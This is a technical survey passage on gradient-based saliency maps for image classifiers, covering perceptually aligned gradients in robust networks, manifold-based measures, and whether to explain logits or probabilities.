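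This could have been a peculiarity of adversarial training, which uses input gradients in its inner loop. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, therefore tested classifiers made robust by randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and averages the network's outputs. If one class leads clearly in the average, the prediction provably stays the same under any change below a certain ℓ2 size. Kaur and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs with added noise, but without adversarial examples. They then raised the target class's logit within a budget of 40, averaging the gradient over 20 noisy copies at each step.

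The smoothed network produced visible features of the target class, as an adversarially trained network did, while a standard network produced only grain. With strong noise, the procedure tended to produce a single coherent object, and with weak noise it scattered parts of the object over the image. Kaur and colleagues also generated pictures from blurry random starting images. These resembled their classes but were often incoherent. For example, one picture of a solar dish consisted of several overlapping dishes.

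SmoothGrad also averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and this average is the gradient of the averaged logit. A SmoothGrad map of a standard classifier is therefore the plain gradient of a smoothed version of that classifier, which may make different predictions. Kaur and colleagues avoid this mismatch by using the smoothed network as the classifier.

A weakness of the visual test is that someone has to judge the pictures. A review, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), observed that claims about the human alignment of robust networks rested mostly on visualisations and lacked a rigorous definition. The starting photograph also helps, since a dog already has fur, eyes and four legs, so the procedure needs to add little to make a cat.

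Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random pixels, which removed any help from the starting image. For each of 18 CIFAR-10 networks, they changed the pixels to raise the log-probability of a class until the network gave it a probability above 90%. The final images looked like static for the standard network and for a network with 43% robust accuracy (the share of test images classified correctly under attack). A network with 60% robust accuracy produced a recognisable dog and horse. One with 71% produced a recognisable dog, horse and deer, but the other seven classes were still hard to make out.

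This test is harder than the usual one, both because of its starting point and because the climb ends as soon as the probability exceeds 90%, whereas a large fixed budget lets the changes accumulate. Even so, the results show that alignment is a matter of degree and varies between the classes of a single network. Salvatore and colleagues also took the images that a network confidently assigns to one class and estimated how many independent directions they vary in. The estimate was about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions for a standard network and about 250 for the most robust networks. Real photographs of a class vary in only about 10 by the same measure. The recognisable images came from the classes with the fewest directions.

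### Training a network to have aligned gradients

If robustness produces aligned gradients, perhaps aligned gradients also produce robustness. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested this by training networks to have such gradients without showing them any altered images. To the usual loss they added a penalty

λ Σ_c [ 1 − cos(∇S_c(x), g_c(x)) ]

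where cos is the cosine similarity, g_c(x) is a target direction for class c, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The cosine depends only on direction, so the penalty does not simply make the gradients smaller, which is known to increase robustness by itself.

There is no single correct choice of g_c(x), because an image can become more cat-like in many ways. Ganz and colleagues tried three crude choices, each pointing from the training image towards a representative of the class: an arbitrary image from the class, the average of all images in the class, or the image in the class most similar to the training image.

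Their fourth choice comes from probability theory. Let p(x|y) be the density of images in class y, so that typical pictures of the class have high density, and let p(x) be the density of images in general. Bayes' rule gives

∇ log p(y|x) = ∇ log p(x|y) − ∇ log p(x)

The left side is the gradient of a perfect classifier's log-probability. The gradient of a log-density with respect to the image is called the score of the distribution, and it points in the direction that makes the image more typical. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, estimates this score. Ganz and colleagues subtracted the score for images in general from the score for images of the class and used the difference as their target.

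They then attacked the networks with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10. The budget was 0.5 for ℓ2 attacks and 8/255 for ℓ∞ attacks.

| Training | Unmodified images | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradients towards one picture per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
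| Gradients towards the class average | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Gradients towards the most similar picture | 80.7% | 42.1% | 7.5% |
| Gradients along the difference of scores | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

So the link holds in both directions, at least in these experiments. Networks trained with a larger λ gave more convincing pictures in the visual test and were more robust. On STL, with only 5,000 training images, the score-based method beat ℓ2 adversarial training by about 20 percentage points, both on unmodified images and under an ℓ2 attack.

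It is less clear that the network is protected because its gradients are meaningful to people. Using a single arbitrary image of each class as the target raised accuracy under ℓ2 attack from zero to 47%, even though one image represents a class poorly. A simpler explanation is that all four targets consist of broad shapes with little fine detail, so a network trained towards them loses its sensitivity to the fine detail that attackers exploit. The better results with the score-based target fit either explanation. Ganz and colleagues also judged alignment by eye because they had no numerical measure of it.

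Accuracy on unmodified images fell by 12 to 15 points with the ResNet-18. This drop would be expected if the standard network had been using many weak patterns, as in the model of Tsipras and colleagues. But the score-based method raised accuracy on unmodified images from 80.5% to 85.8% with a vision transformer, a network that relates image patches through attention layers, so the loss is not inevitable. Ganz and colleagues attribute this gain to the small size of CIFAR-10, which means such a flexible network needs extra constraints.

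### A numerical measure of alignment

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, used the score of the data distribution as a yardstick. If moving along a gradient should make an image more typical of a class, then the gradient should resemble ∇ log p(x|y), which points in that direction by definition. A diffusion model provides an estimate:

∇ log p(x|y) ≈ (D(x) − x) / σ²

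D(x) is the model's prediction of the clean image behind x, and σ is the noise level. For a pixel with value 0.6, a predicted clean value of 0.5 and a σ of 0.5 give an estimate of (0.5 − 0.6)/0.5² = −0.4, so darkening that pixel would make the image more typical.

To compare the classifier's gradient with this estimate, Srinivas and colleagues treated both as pictures and computed their Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS), which compares the activations that two pictures produce inside AlexNet, an early deep image classifier. LPIPS agrees well with people's judgements of whether two photographs look similar. A pixel-by-pixel comparison would be less suitable, since shifting an outline by one pixel could ruin the match even though nobody would notice the shift.

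By Bayes' rule, a perfect classifier's log-probability gradient is the score for the class minus the general score, as in the target Ganz and colleagues used. Srinivas and colleagues instead compare gradients with the score for the class alone. Suppose cats and dogs both usually appear on smooth grass. Smoothing a rough patch of grass makes an image more typical of either class, so it contributes to both scores but cancels in the difference. A gradient can therefore match the class score more closely by capturing structure that does not help to tell the classes apart. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that the class score is a stand-in for the perfect classifier's gradient, which nobody can compute.

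### Why alignment peaks at intermediate robustness

Their explanation of alignment starts from the observation that nearly all possible arrays of pixel values look like static. Natural images are thought to lie close to the data manifold, a much smaller curved surface within the space of all arrays. The manifold's tangent space at a photograph contains the directions of small changes that keep the image natural, such as tilting a dog's head or dimming the light. Changes perpendicular to the tangent space add something like static.

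A classifier f is robust off the manifold if its output responds less to perpendicular changes than to changes in general. Srinivas and colleagues express this as a ratio. Let u be random noise and u_off its perpendicular part. Then f is off-manifold robust with constant ρ if

E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²] ≤ ρ

where E denotes the average over the noise. On-manifold robustness means in the same way that the output responds little to noise within the tangent space.

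For very small noise, f(x + u) − f(x) is close to g·u, where g is the gradient of f. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, the ratio becomes ‖g_off‖²/‖g‖², the share of the gradient's squared length that is perpendicular to the manifold. For example, if the first of two dimensions lies along the manifold, a gradient of (3, 4) has a ratio of 16/25, or 0.64. Off-manifold robustness is therefore equivalent to having a gradient that lies along the manifold, as Srinivas and colleagues prove in general. The open questions are why robust training should produce this property and whether people find such gradients meaningful.

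The first is puzzling because the usual methods of robust training treat all directions alike. Srinivas and colleagues answer with the example of a penalty on the size of the gradient, which splits into two parts:

loss + λ‖g‖² = loss + λ‖g_on‖² + λ‖g_off‖²

A classifier has to respond to some changes along the manifold to tell cats from dogs. Reducing g_on therefore lowers accuracy on the training images, while reducing g_off, the part perpendicular to the manifold, does not. A mild penalty should mostly remove g_off, and only a strong one should affect g_on.

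They checked this with ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, trained to many levels of robustness with a penalty on the gradient's size, randomised smoothing, or adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget. They estimated the tangent space with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a short code and reconstructs them. Networks with little or no robust training responded more to changes off the manifold than to changes along it. As robustness increased, the response to changes off the manifold fell while the response to changes along it stayed roughly constant. Beyond a certain point, the response along the manifold fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply.

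With all three methods, the similarity between gradient and score rose with robustness, peaked and then declined. The peak occurred in networks that were insensitive to changes off the manifold but still responded to changes along it. Srinivas and colleagues call these networks "Bayes-aligned" because the best possible classifier would behave the same way. Past the peak, training suppresses the network's response to the features that distinguish the classes, so the gradient shows less of them.

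Experiments on larger datasets are consistent with these findings over the range of robustness tested. Srinivas and colleagues used existing robust networks for full-sized ImageNet photographs, and similarity only rose with robustness. For a version of ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, they trained excessively robust networks themselves and again found the decline. They have not rigorously proved that robust training must lead to off-manifold robustness.

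Their account of what people find meaningful is more speculative. They divide each image into a signal, which carries information about the class, and a distractor, which carries none, and they prove that the best possible classifier's gradient contains only signal. They propose that people find a gradient perceptually aligned exactly when it contains only signal. In one test, they added the letter "A" to MNIST digits as a distractor. A standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network.

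The proposal fails for the classifier that recognises cats by their checked blanket. If most cats in the data lie on such blankets, the checks carry information about the class and so belong to the signal. The best possible classifier for that data would use them, and following its gradient would add checks to a picture. The proposal would count this gradient as perceptually aligned, although adding checks does not make a picture more cat-like. In their example of cats and dogs, Srinivas and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that the background is unrelated to the label.

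### The share of a gradient in the tangent space

In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2023) measured alignment with the manifold directly, without using a score. They projected a gradient onto the tangent space and divided the length of the projection by the length of the gradient. This ratio is 1 if the gradient lies within the tangent space and 0 if it is perpendicular to it. For a random vector, the expected ratio is about √(k/d), where k is the dimension of the manifold and d is the number of pixel values.

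The manifold of real photographs is unknown, so Bordt and colleagues also built a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly. They trained an autoencoder on MNIST, fed random codes of 10 numbers into its decoder, and collected the resulting digits of 32 by 32 pixels. Differentiating the decoder gives the tangent space. The random baseline is √(10/1024), or about 0.1.

The gradient's average share was 0.31 for a standard network and 0.68 for an adversarially trained one. These shares mean that about 10% and 46% of the gradient's squared length, respectively, lies in the tangent space. A random gradient would have 1% there, so the standard gradient is far from random, but most of it still points in directions that don't look like a digit. Robust training also increased the share on CIFAR-10 and two sets of medical images, where Bordt and colleagues had to estimate the manifold from a trained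 autoencoder.

They also tested whether maps with a larger share look more meaningful to people. For the artificial digits, participants preferred the tangent part of a map to the perpendicular part in all 580 decisions. When they compared different maps of the same digit, they chose the one with the larger share in 315 of 458 decisions. The preference was weaker for these complete maps, which mix the two parts.

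This measure also has a problem when used to compare explanation methods on one network. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad generally scored higher than the plain gradient, with gradient times input reaching a share of 0.40 for the standard network. In 217 of 253 decisions on CIFAR-10, participants judged that gradient times input highlighted the object better than the plain gradient did. Bordt and colleagues take this as evidence that maps closer to the manifold also explain more. But, as the randomisation tests showed, multiplying by the pixel values copies part of the photograph into the map, which can bring the map closer to the manifold without revealing anything more about the classifier.

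Even a gradient that lies entirely within the tangent space may mean nothing to a person. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, cite several studies that found adversarial examples on the manifold, which are natural-looking images that a network misclassifies although people see no reason for the label. We can therefore use the tangent share to judge whether a change would look natural, but not whether it would look like the class in question.

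### From a natural look to an explanation

Perceptual alignment of the plain gradient is a property of the classifier, so it cannot be used to test the gradient as an explanation method. Gradients from standard and robust networks differ in how meaningful they look to people, but the same formula gives the exact derivative in both cases. The difference in appearance therefore comes from the classifier.

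There is good evidence that the speckle in a standard network's gradient at least partly reflects what the network responds to. When Salvatore and colleagues started from random pixels and followed the gradient, the standard network assigned a class more than 90% confidence even though the image looked like static. Its output must therefore depend on patterns that people cannot see. A map that showed only a clean outline of the object would hide this dependence.

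Tsipras and colleagues use a model to show that such patterns can affect how a network classifies ordinary photographs, not just artificial images. Their small experiment with real images also suggests this. They trained linear classifiers, whose gradients are their weights, to tell fives from sevens in MNIST. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels only weakly related to the label, while the robust one gave them none.

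This is less settled for deep networks. Salvatore and colleagues list reliance on predictive but fragile features as only one of several proposed causes of adversarial examples, and they add another of their own. Tsipras and colleagues also note that a classifier trained on limited data can pick up fragile features that match the labels only by chance in that sample. The gradient would accurately reflect these features too, so the speckle in a faithful gradient may not show patterns that help the classifier on new images.

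None of this makes a robust network's gradient suitable for explaining a standard network, because the two can differ in accuracy and in the features they use, as the strong and weak features in the mathematical model illustrate. Zaher and colleagues use robust networks more carefully. They want to show how a photograph would have to change for a standard classifier to give it another label. They look for a gradual path between two images, using an image generator to keep every step natural and the internal features of a robust network to measure how far apart the steps are. The standard classifier must assign the new label to the final image. This shows that one natural-looking change is enough to alter the prediction, but not that the classifier is most sensitive to such changes, because the generator and the robust network have already excluded changes that look like static.

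Someone who needs readable gradients can instead use a robust classifier from the start, so that the gradient describes the model that makes the decisions. But viewers may take a familiar-looking map as a sign that the classifier recognises things as they do. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) asked 65 graduate students how much the maps of standard and robust networks made them trust a classification, and the answers to that question depend on the viewer as well as the network.

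Adversarially robust classifiers may not categorize images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik (2026) asked 60 people to choose between two categories for images designed to make pairs of classifiers disagree. On these deliberately difficult images, 17 robust ImageNet classifiers agreed with the participants 67.3% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. The participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

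## Equal classifiers with different logit gradients

Robust training changes a network's gradients by changing how the network classifies. But two classifiers can also have completely different logit gradients while giving every image exactly the same probabilities, as Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) pointed out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. A saliency map made from a logit's gradient may therefore highlight pixels that don't affect the choice of class.

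### A shift that the softmax removes

Raising all the logits by the same amount leaves the probabilities as they were, and the amount can differ from image to image. Let g(x) be any function of the image, and add it to the logit of every class:

exp(S_c(x) + g(x)) / Σ_k exp(S_k(x) + g(x)) = exp(S_c(x)) / Σ_k exp(S_k(x))

The factor exp(g(x)) multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The altered classifier makes the same predictions with the same confidence on every image. But its logit gradient for class c is ∇S_c(x) + ∇g(x), and a suitable g could make this show any pattern. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own".

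*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect with Grad-CAM heatmaps that should locate a soccer ball. Adding the same term to all of a network's logits changed the heatmap computed from the logit but not the one computed from the probability.

Nobody adds such a term to a classifier in normal use. However, the usual training loss, the cross-entropy −log P_y(x) for the correct class y, depends only on the probabilities, so it is the same for the original network and the altered one.

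### The contrastive gradient

The shift disappears if we differentiate the logarithm of the probability instead of the logit. From the softmax formula, log P_c(x) = S_c(x) − log Σ_k exp(S_k(x)), and therefore

∇ log P_c(x) = ∇S_c(x) − Σ_k P_k(x) ∇S_k(x)

The contrastive gradient of class c is the logit gradient of c minus the probability-weighted average of all the logit gradients. Adding the same function g of the input to every logit adds ∇g to the first term and, because the probabilities sum to 1, also to the average, so the two additions cancel. The gradient of the training loss, which Tsipras and colleagues plotted for their robust networks, is the contrastive gradient of the correct class with its sign reversed.

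The formula also splits each logit gradient into the contrastive gradient, which depends on the class, and the weighted average, which is the same for all classes on a given image. A shift changes only the weighted average.

A classifier that sorts four-pixel images into three classes shows how much the common part can matter. Its logits are weighted sums of the pixel values, with weights (2, 0, 1, 0) for class 1, (0, 2, 1, 0) for class 2 and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class 3. For the image (1, 0, 1, 0), the logits are 3, 1 and 1, and the probabilities are about 0.787, 0.107 and 0.107.

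| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Logit gradient of class 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted average of the three logit gradients | 1.574 | 0.213 | 1 | 0.107 |
| Contrastive gradient of class 1 | 0.426 | −0.213 | 0 | −0.107 |
| Logit gradient of class 1 after the shift | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Contrastive gradient of class 1 after the shift | 0.426 | −0.213 | 0 | −0.107 |

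Pixel 3 adds 1 to all three logits, so blacking it out changes the logits to 2, 0 and 0 but not the probabilities. The logit gradient still marks this pixel, while the contrastive gradient there is 0. The logit gradient also leaves out pixels 2 and 4, although brightening either would favour another class and so make class 1 less probable. The contrastive gradient is negative at both.

Adding (0, 0, 0, 5) to the weights of every class leaves the logits for this image at 3, 1 and 1, because pixel 4 is black. In an image where pixel 4 is brighter, the shift raises all three logits by the same amount, so it doesn't change the probabilities. But pixel 4 now dominates the logit map with a positive sign, even though brightening it would still lower the probability of class 1. The gradient-times-input map stays the same here because the pixel's value is 0, but it would change if the same shift were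 made at pixel 3.

### Logits as a model of images

Logit gradients can be arbitrary, yet those of ordinary networks are surprisingly informative, for instance about where an object is. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because the logits also describe which images are typical. They treat exp(S_c(x)) as proportional to the joint density of image x and class c. Applying Bayes' rule to this density gives the softmax formula, so every softmax classifier contains an implicit model of images, even if it wasn't trained to have one. If all classes are equally common, ∇S_c(x) is this model's score for class c, the direction that makes the image more typical of the class.

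On this view, the common part of the logit gradient is the gradient of log Σ_k exp(S_k(x)), which measures how typical the image is regardless of class. Adding g to the logits therefore changes which images are typical under the implicit model, but not how the classifier labels them.

Srinivas and Fleuret's hypothesis was that logit gradients look meaningful when the implicit model resembles the distribution of real images. To test it, they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and tried to raise or lower the resemblance. They raised it with score matching, an older technique for training generative models. The aim is to bring ∇S_c close to the score of the real data. That score is unknown, but an algebraic identity shows that one can instead minimise the average over the training images of

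(sum of the second derivatives of S_c) + ½‖∇S_c‖²

This quantity is low when real images lie near peaks of the logit, where the slope is small and nearby images get lower values. Computing second derivatives for a large network takes a lot of computation, so Srinivas and Fleuret estimated their sum from the average change in the logit when they added a little noise to the image. To lower the resemblance, they trained another network to have larger second derivatives, up to a ceiling (anti-score-matching). For comparison, they trained one with only a penalty on the size of the gradient.

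They then changed random inputs to raise the logit of a class, and used a separately trained classifier to check whether the resulting images belonged to that class.

| Training | Accuracy on test photographs | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Penalty on gradient size | 76.6% | 80.1% |

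The gradient maps followed the same pattern. Those from score matching and the gradient penalty looked most like the objects, and those from anti-score-matching were the noisiest.

The results support a link between the implicit model and how the gradients look, but they do not show that the implicit model is the cause. The best images came from the gradient penalty, which has no term for second derivatives. Later experiments by Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju showed that a mild penalty of this kind also makes a network less sensitive to changes that look like static, which could explain the cleaner maps equally well. Srinivas and Fleuret say they cannot explain why standard training would align the implicit model with real images.

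They also replaced the pixels that each map ranked as least important and measured how much accuracy remained. They repeated the test with the standard network making all the predictions and the other networks supplying the maps, because some networks might tolerate missing pixels better than others. Maps from the score-matched and penalised networks identified unimportant pixels better than the standard network's own gradient did. This result casts doubt on treating success on such a test as proof of faithfulness, since these maps came from networks with different weights. The maps may have done better because they were better at separating object from background.

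Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients to explain classifiers. They also recommend that pixel-deletion tests measure the change in probability or accuracy, because a change in the logit again reflects the implicit model.

### Training only the last layer

The freedom to shift the logits is easiest to see in a network's last layer. This layer computes each logit as S_k = w_k · a(x), where a(x) are the features from the layers below. Adding the same vector Δw to every w_k adds Δw · a(x) to every logit, so the probabilities stay the same. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) used this method to build two equivalent last layers, or heads, on top of identical lower layers.

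Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides a class's logit among the units of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels. In one test, LRP was used to explain the class "bighorn", a wild sheep, for two classifier heads that give the same probabilities for every image. Each map was scored by the share of its positive values that fell on the correct picture in a grid of several. One head scored 65.7% and the other 11.9%.

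Gairola and colleagues constructed this pair to make the point, and ordinary training need not produce such extreme shifts, as a short calculation suggests. One step of gradient descent on the cross-entropy changes w_k in proportion to (t_k − P_k) a(x), where t_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Both t_k and P_k sum to 1 over the classes, so the changes to the weight vectors sum to zero and their unweighted average stays at its starting value. This average therefore depends on the random initial weights and any penalty on large weights, but not on the images.

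The more practical finding in *How to Probe* concerns heads trained with a different loss, binary cross-entropy. It treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and turns its logit into a probability with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−S)). This loss does penalise a common shift. For example, an absent class with a logit of −4 has a probability of about 0.02. Adding 5 to every logit raises that probability to 0.73, which increases the loss.

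Gairola and colleagues trained both kinds of head on the same frozen networks. With LRP on conventional ResNet-50 networks, binary cross-entropy raised the grid score from 52% to 92% for a network pretrained with DINO, a method that uses no class labels. For CLIP, a network pretrained on pictures and their captions, it rose from 19% to 51%. Classification accuracy hardly changed. Integrated Gradients also improved, as did LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of an image.

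Gradient times input and Grad-CAM were exceptions. They improved consistently only on B-cos networks, whose layers scale each unit's output by how closely its input aligns with its weights, so that training pushes weights and inputs into alignment. The results for networks pretrained with class labels show how large the difference between the two kinds of network can be:

| Network and method | Score with cross-entropy | Score with binary cross-entropy |
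|---|---|---|
| Conventional, gradient times input | 10% | 18% |
| Conventional, Integrated Gradients | 14% | 28% |
| Conventional, LRP | 9% | 32% |
| Conventional, Grad-CAM | 16% | 42% |
| B-cos, gradient times input | 15% | 65% |
| B-cos, Integrated Gradients | 24% | 86% |
| B-cos, Grad-CAM | 14% | 72% |

Gradient times input improved on this conventional network, but its score remained low, and the gain did not hold across the other pretraining methods. Gairola and colleagues attribute this to noisy gradients in conventional networks. They did not test the plain gradient, but it contains the same noise. A better head cannot remove this noise, because it arises in the layers below.

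It is less certain that the shift explains the gains. Gairola and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and two heads trained with different losses can also rely on different features. One could separate the two explanations by computing the cross-entropy head's maps from the log-probability, which removes any shift but leaves the head unchanged. In related work, *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) subtracts the heatmap of a competing class, and *Beyond Softmax* (2025) adds a branch with sigmoid outputs to the network.

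### The case for explaining probabilities

People who ask why a classifier chose one class often want to know why it didn't choose a similar one. In *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020) use a photograph of a spoonbill, a pink wading bird. An ordinary Grad-CAM heatmap for "spoonbill" covers the bird's body. Their contrastive heatmap for "spoonbill" rather than "flamingo" highlights the neck, because a flamingo's neck is longer and S-shaped.

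Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, extend this kind of comparison to all the other classes at once. For a target class t they compute

∇S_t − Σ_(s≠t) α_s ∇S_s, with α_s = P_s / (1 − P_t)

The weights α_s sum to 1 and are largest for the closest competitors. In the four-pixel example, both competitors have a weight of 0.5, and the result for class 1 is (2, −1, 0, −0.5). Multiplying this by 1 − P_t, or 0.213, gives the contrastive gradient in the table. Multiplying that by P_t gives the gradient of the probability itself. The three vectors differ only in length, so they produce the same map after rescaling. A single backward pass from the probability is enough to compute this map.

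Wang and Wang compared this contrast with two simpler ones on photographs of birds in 200 classes. Subtracting only the strongest competing class makes the maps of the top two classes exact negatives of each other and leaves out the third class. Subtracting the plain average of the other 199 classes left the Grad-CAM heatmap almost unchanged. They explain that positive and negative values from the other classes cancel in the sum, and that dividing by 199 shrinks it further. Cross-entropy training makes such cancellation likely because it does not change the average weight vector of the last layer.

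Their main experiment with input gradients used nine networks and the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet. For each kind of gradient, they changed every pixel value very slightly in the direction given by the sign of its entry. Steps along the weighted contrast raised the target class's probability and the accuracy the most. Steps along the logit gradient raised the logit but did not reliably raise the probability.

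The four-pixel classifier behaves the same way if its pixel values are allowed to fall slightly below 0. A step of 0.1 along the signs of the logit gradient raises the logit of class 1 from 3 to 3.3 and its probability from 0.787 to 0.819. A step of the same size along the signs of the contrastive gradient raises the logit only to 3.2 but raises the probability to 0.840, because it also lowers the other two logits.

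Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the experiment and confirmed its main result. They had to correct an equation and learned from Wang and Wang that the limit on each pixel's change had been 0.003, not the published 0.001. They also object that the result is to be expected, because the gradient of the probability points in the direction that raises the probability fastest and so beats the gradient of the logit on that measure. The experiment confirms that the two targets differ in practice, but it cannot show which one should be explained.

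A second experiment is somewhat more informative because it uses larger changes. Wang and Wang used bird photographs in which the second most probable class had a probability above 0.1. They blurred everything except the regions that a Grad-CAM heatmap marked as positive for that class. They then measured that class's share of the top two classes' combined probability.

| Second class's share | Wang and Wang | Eriksson and colleagues |
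|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 0.290 | 0.288 |
| Positive regions of the logit heatmap kept | 0.406 | 0.461 |
| Positive regions of the probability heatmap kept | 0.776 | 0.759 |
| Negative regions of the logit heatmap kept | 0.418 | 0.402 |
| Negative regions of the probability heatmap kept | 0.137 | 0.199 |

Keeping the regions that the logit heatmap marked as evidence against the second class raised that class's share about as much as keeping the regions marked as evidence for it. The heatmap's signs therefore carried almost no information about the choice between the two birds. Eriksson and colleagues blurred equally many pixels for both kinds of heatmap, so region size does not explain the difference between them. But they could not reproduce the look of the published heatmaps, and theirs had much larger negative areas.

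The advantage also depends on having a close competing class. Eriksson and colleagues tested photographs in which the second class had a probability below 0.1 and the top class averaged 0.985. Keeping the top class's positive regions gave nearly the same result with either heatmap (0.981 for the logit and 0.979 for the probability). On such images, the contrastive map is close to the ordinary one. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that this is because the many unlikely classes cancel one another in the weighted sum and the dominant class's gradient is several times larger than the others.

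### The case for explaining logits

The usual argument for taking gradients of logits is that softmax saturates. *GAUGE* (2026), a method for classifying from several kinds of data when some are missing, uses the logit of the predicted class for this reason. The gradients of both P_t and log P_t contain the factor 1 − P_t, which shrinks towards zero as the network becomes more confident. Comparing gradient sizes would therefore suggest that a confident prediction depends on almost nothing.

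Rescaling fixes this problem for a single map, because the shrinking factor is the same for every pixel. The problem matters more when someone compares or averages gradients from different images, because images the model classifies confidently then contribute little. Integrated Gradients has a similar problem, because the factor changes along the path from the baseline to the image. Srinivas and Fleuret add that when the gradient is nearly zero, small random effects of training can dominate it, and rescaling would amplify those too.

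Two classifiers with almost identical probabilities can still have very different contrastive gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret add a small, high-frequency ripple, ε sin(mx), to the loss. If ε is 0.001 and m is 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its slope can change by as much as 10. This is a weaker problem than the shift, because the ripple changes the predictions slightly, whereas adding g to the logits does not change them at all.

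Explanations of logits often locate objects better than explanations of probabilities. Wang and Wang themselves found this, though they also found that explanations of probabilities bring out the contrast between classes. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports the same advantage for logits, which shrinks as the number of classes grows, and uses logits for its gradient methods. These results are a reason to prefer logits for finding an object, but they are weak evidence for preferring them to explain the choice of class, because features shared by several classes help to locate an object without helping to tell the classes apart.

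The better argument for logits is that they can be used to explain why the network responded to a class at all, rather than why it favored that class over others. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) gives the example of a photograph of a train. Both the carriage and the locomotive contribute to the logit for "passenger car". When the target is a ratio of probabilities, the locomotive counts against "passenger car" because it is evidence for the class "locomotive". Only the logit explanation shows that the network associates locomotives with passenger cars.

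Whether this question has a definite answer depends on what counts as the classifier. Sundararajan and colleagues require that networks with identical outputs for every input get identical explanations. Logit gradients violate this requirement if the output is the list of probabilities, but satisfy it if the output is the list of logits, because a shifted network has different logits. An engineer inspecting one particular network can reasonably treat the logits as the output, since the network computes them. But the part of the gradient that all classes share may then depend more on the initial weights than on anything the network learned about passenger cars. A network trained with binary cross-entropy avoids this difficulty, because the loss fixes the level of every logit, and the gradient of a class's logit points in the same direction as the gradient of its sigmoid probability.

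## Changing the class on one image and in image grids

A classifier with a thousand classes has a thousand logit gradients for every photograph. Researchers test whether these gradients are class-sensitive in two main ways. Some keep the photograph, change the class and measure how much the gradient map changes. Others put photographs of different classes into one grid and check whether the map for each class falls on the matching photograph. The grid gives researchers an idea of where each map should fall, assuming the network finds its evidence for a class only in that class's photograph.

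### The most and the least likely class

Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *There and Back Again*, took 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one per class, and used VGG-16 to compute two maps for each, one explaining the most probable class and the other the least probable. For one photograph, these classes were Welsh corgi and black widow spider. The photograph contains no spider, so the spider map should be uninformative, and its rank correlation with the corgi map should be close to zero.

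Rebuffi and colleagues found that the correlation for guided backpropagation was close to 1 at every layer they tested, as the theory of Nie and colleagues suggests. For the gradient, the correlation depended on how they combined the channels at each position (the three colours, if the map is made at the input). It was negative when they summed the signed values, which they take to mean that the network has learned to treat evidence for one class as evidence against the other.

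The usual saliency map keeps only the absolute values of the gradient and discards the signs. In the extreme case where the gradients of two classes are exact opposites, the signed maps have a correlation of −1, but the absolute maps are identical. A viewer who saw only the absolute maps would miss this difference and conclude that the explanation does not depend on the class.

Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, ran the same comparison on photographs of everyday scenes from COCO and PASCAL VOC, which often contain several objects. They used VGG-16 and ResNet-50 and computed Pearson correlations. Averaged over both datasets and networks, the correlation was 0.461 for the plain gradient, 0.516 for Integrated Gradients, 0.99 for guided backpropagation and 0.013 for Grad-CAM. By this measure, plain gradients depend on the class much more than guided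 backpropagation does and much less than Grad-CAM does.

Gradients for different classes on the same image should be somewhat similar because of how backpropagation works. In the matrix product for the gradient, only the last factor, v_c, depends on the class. The signals for "corgi" and "spider" pass through the same weights, and the same ReLUs block them.

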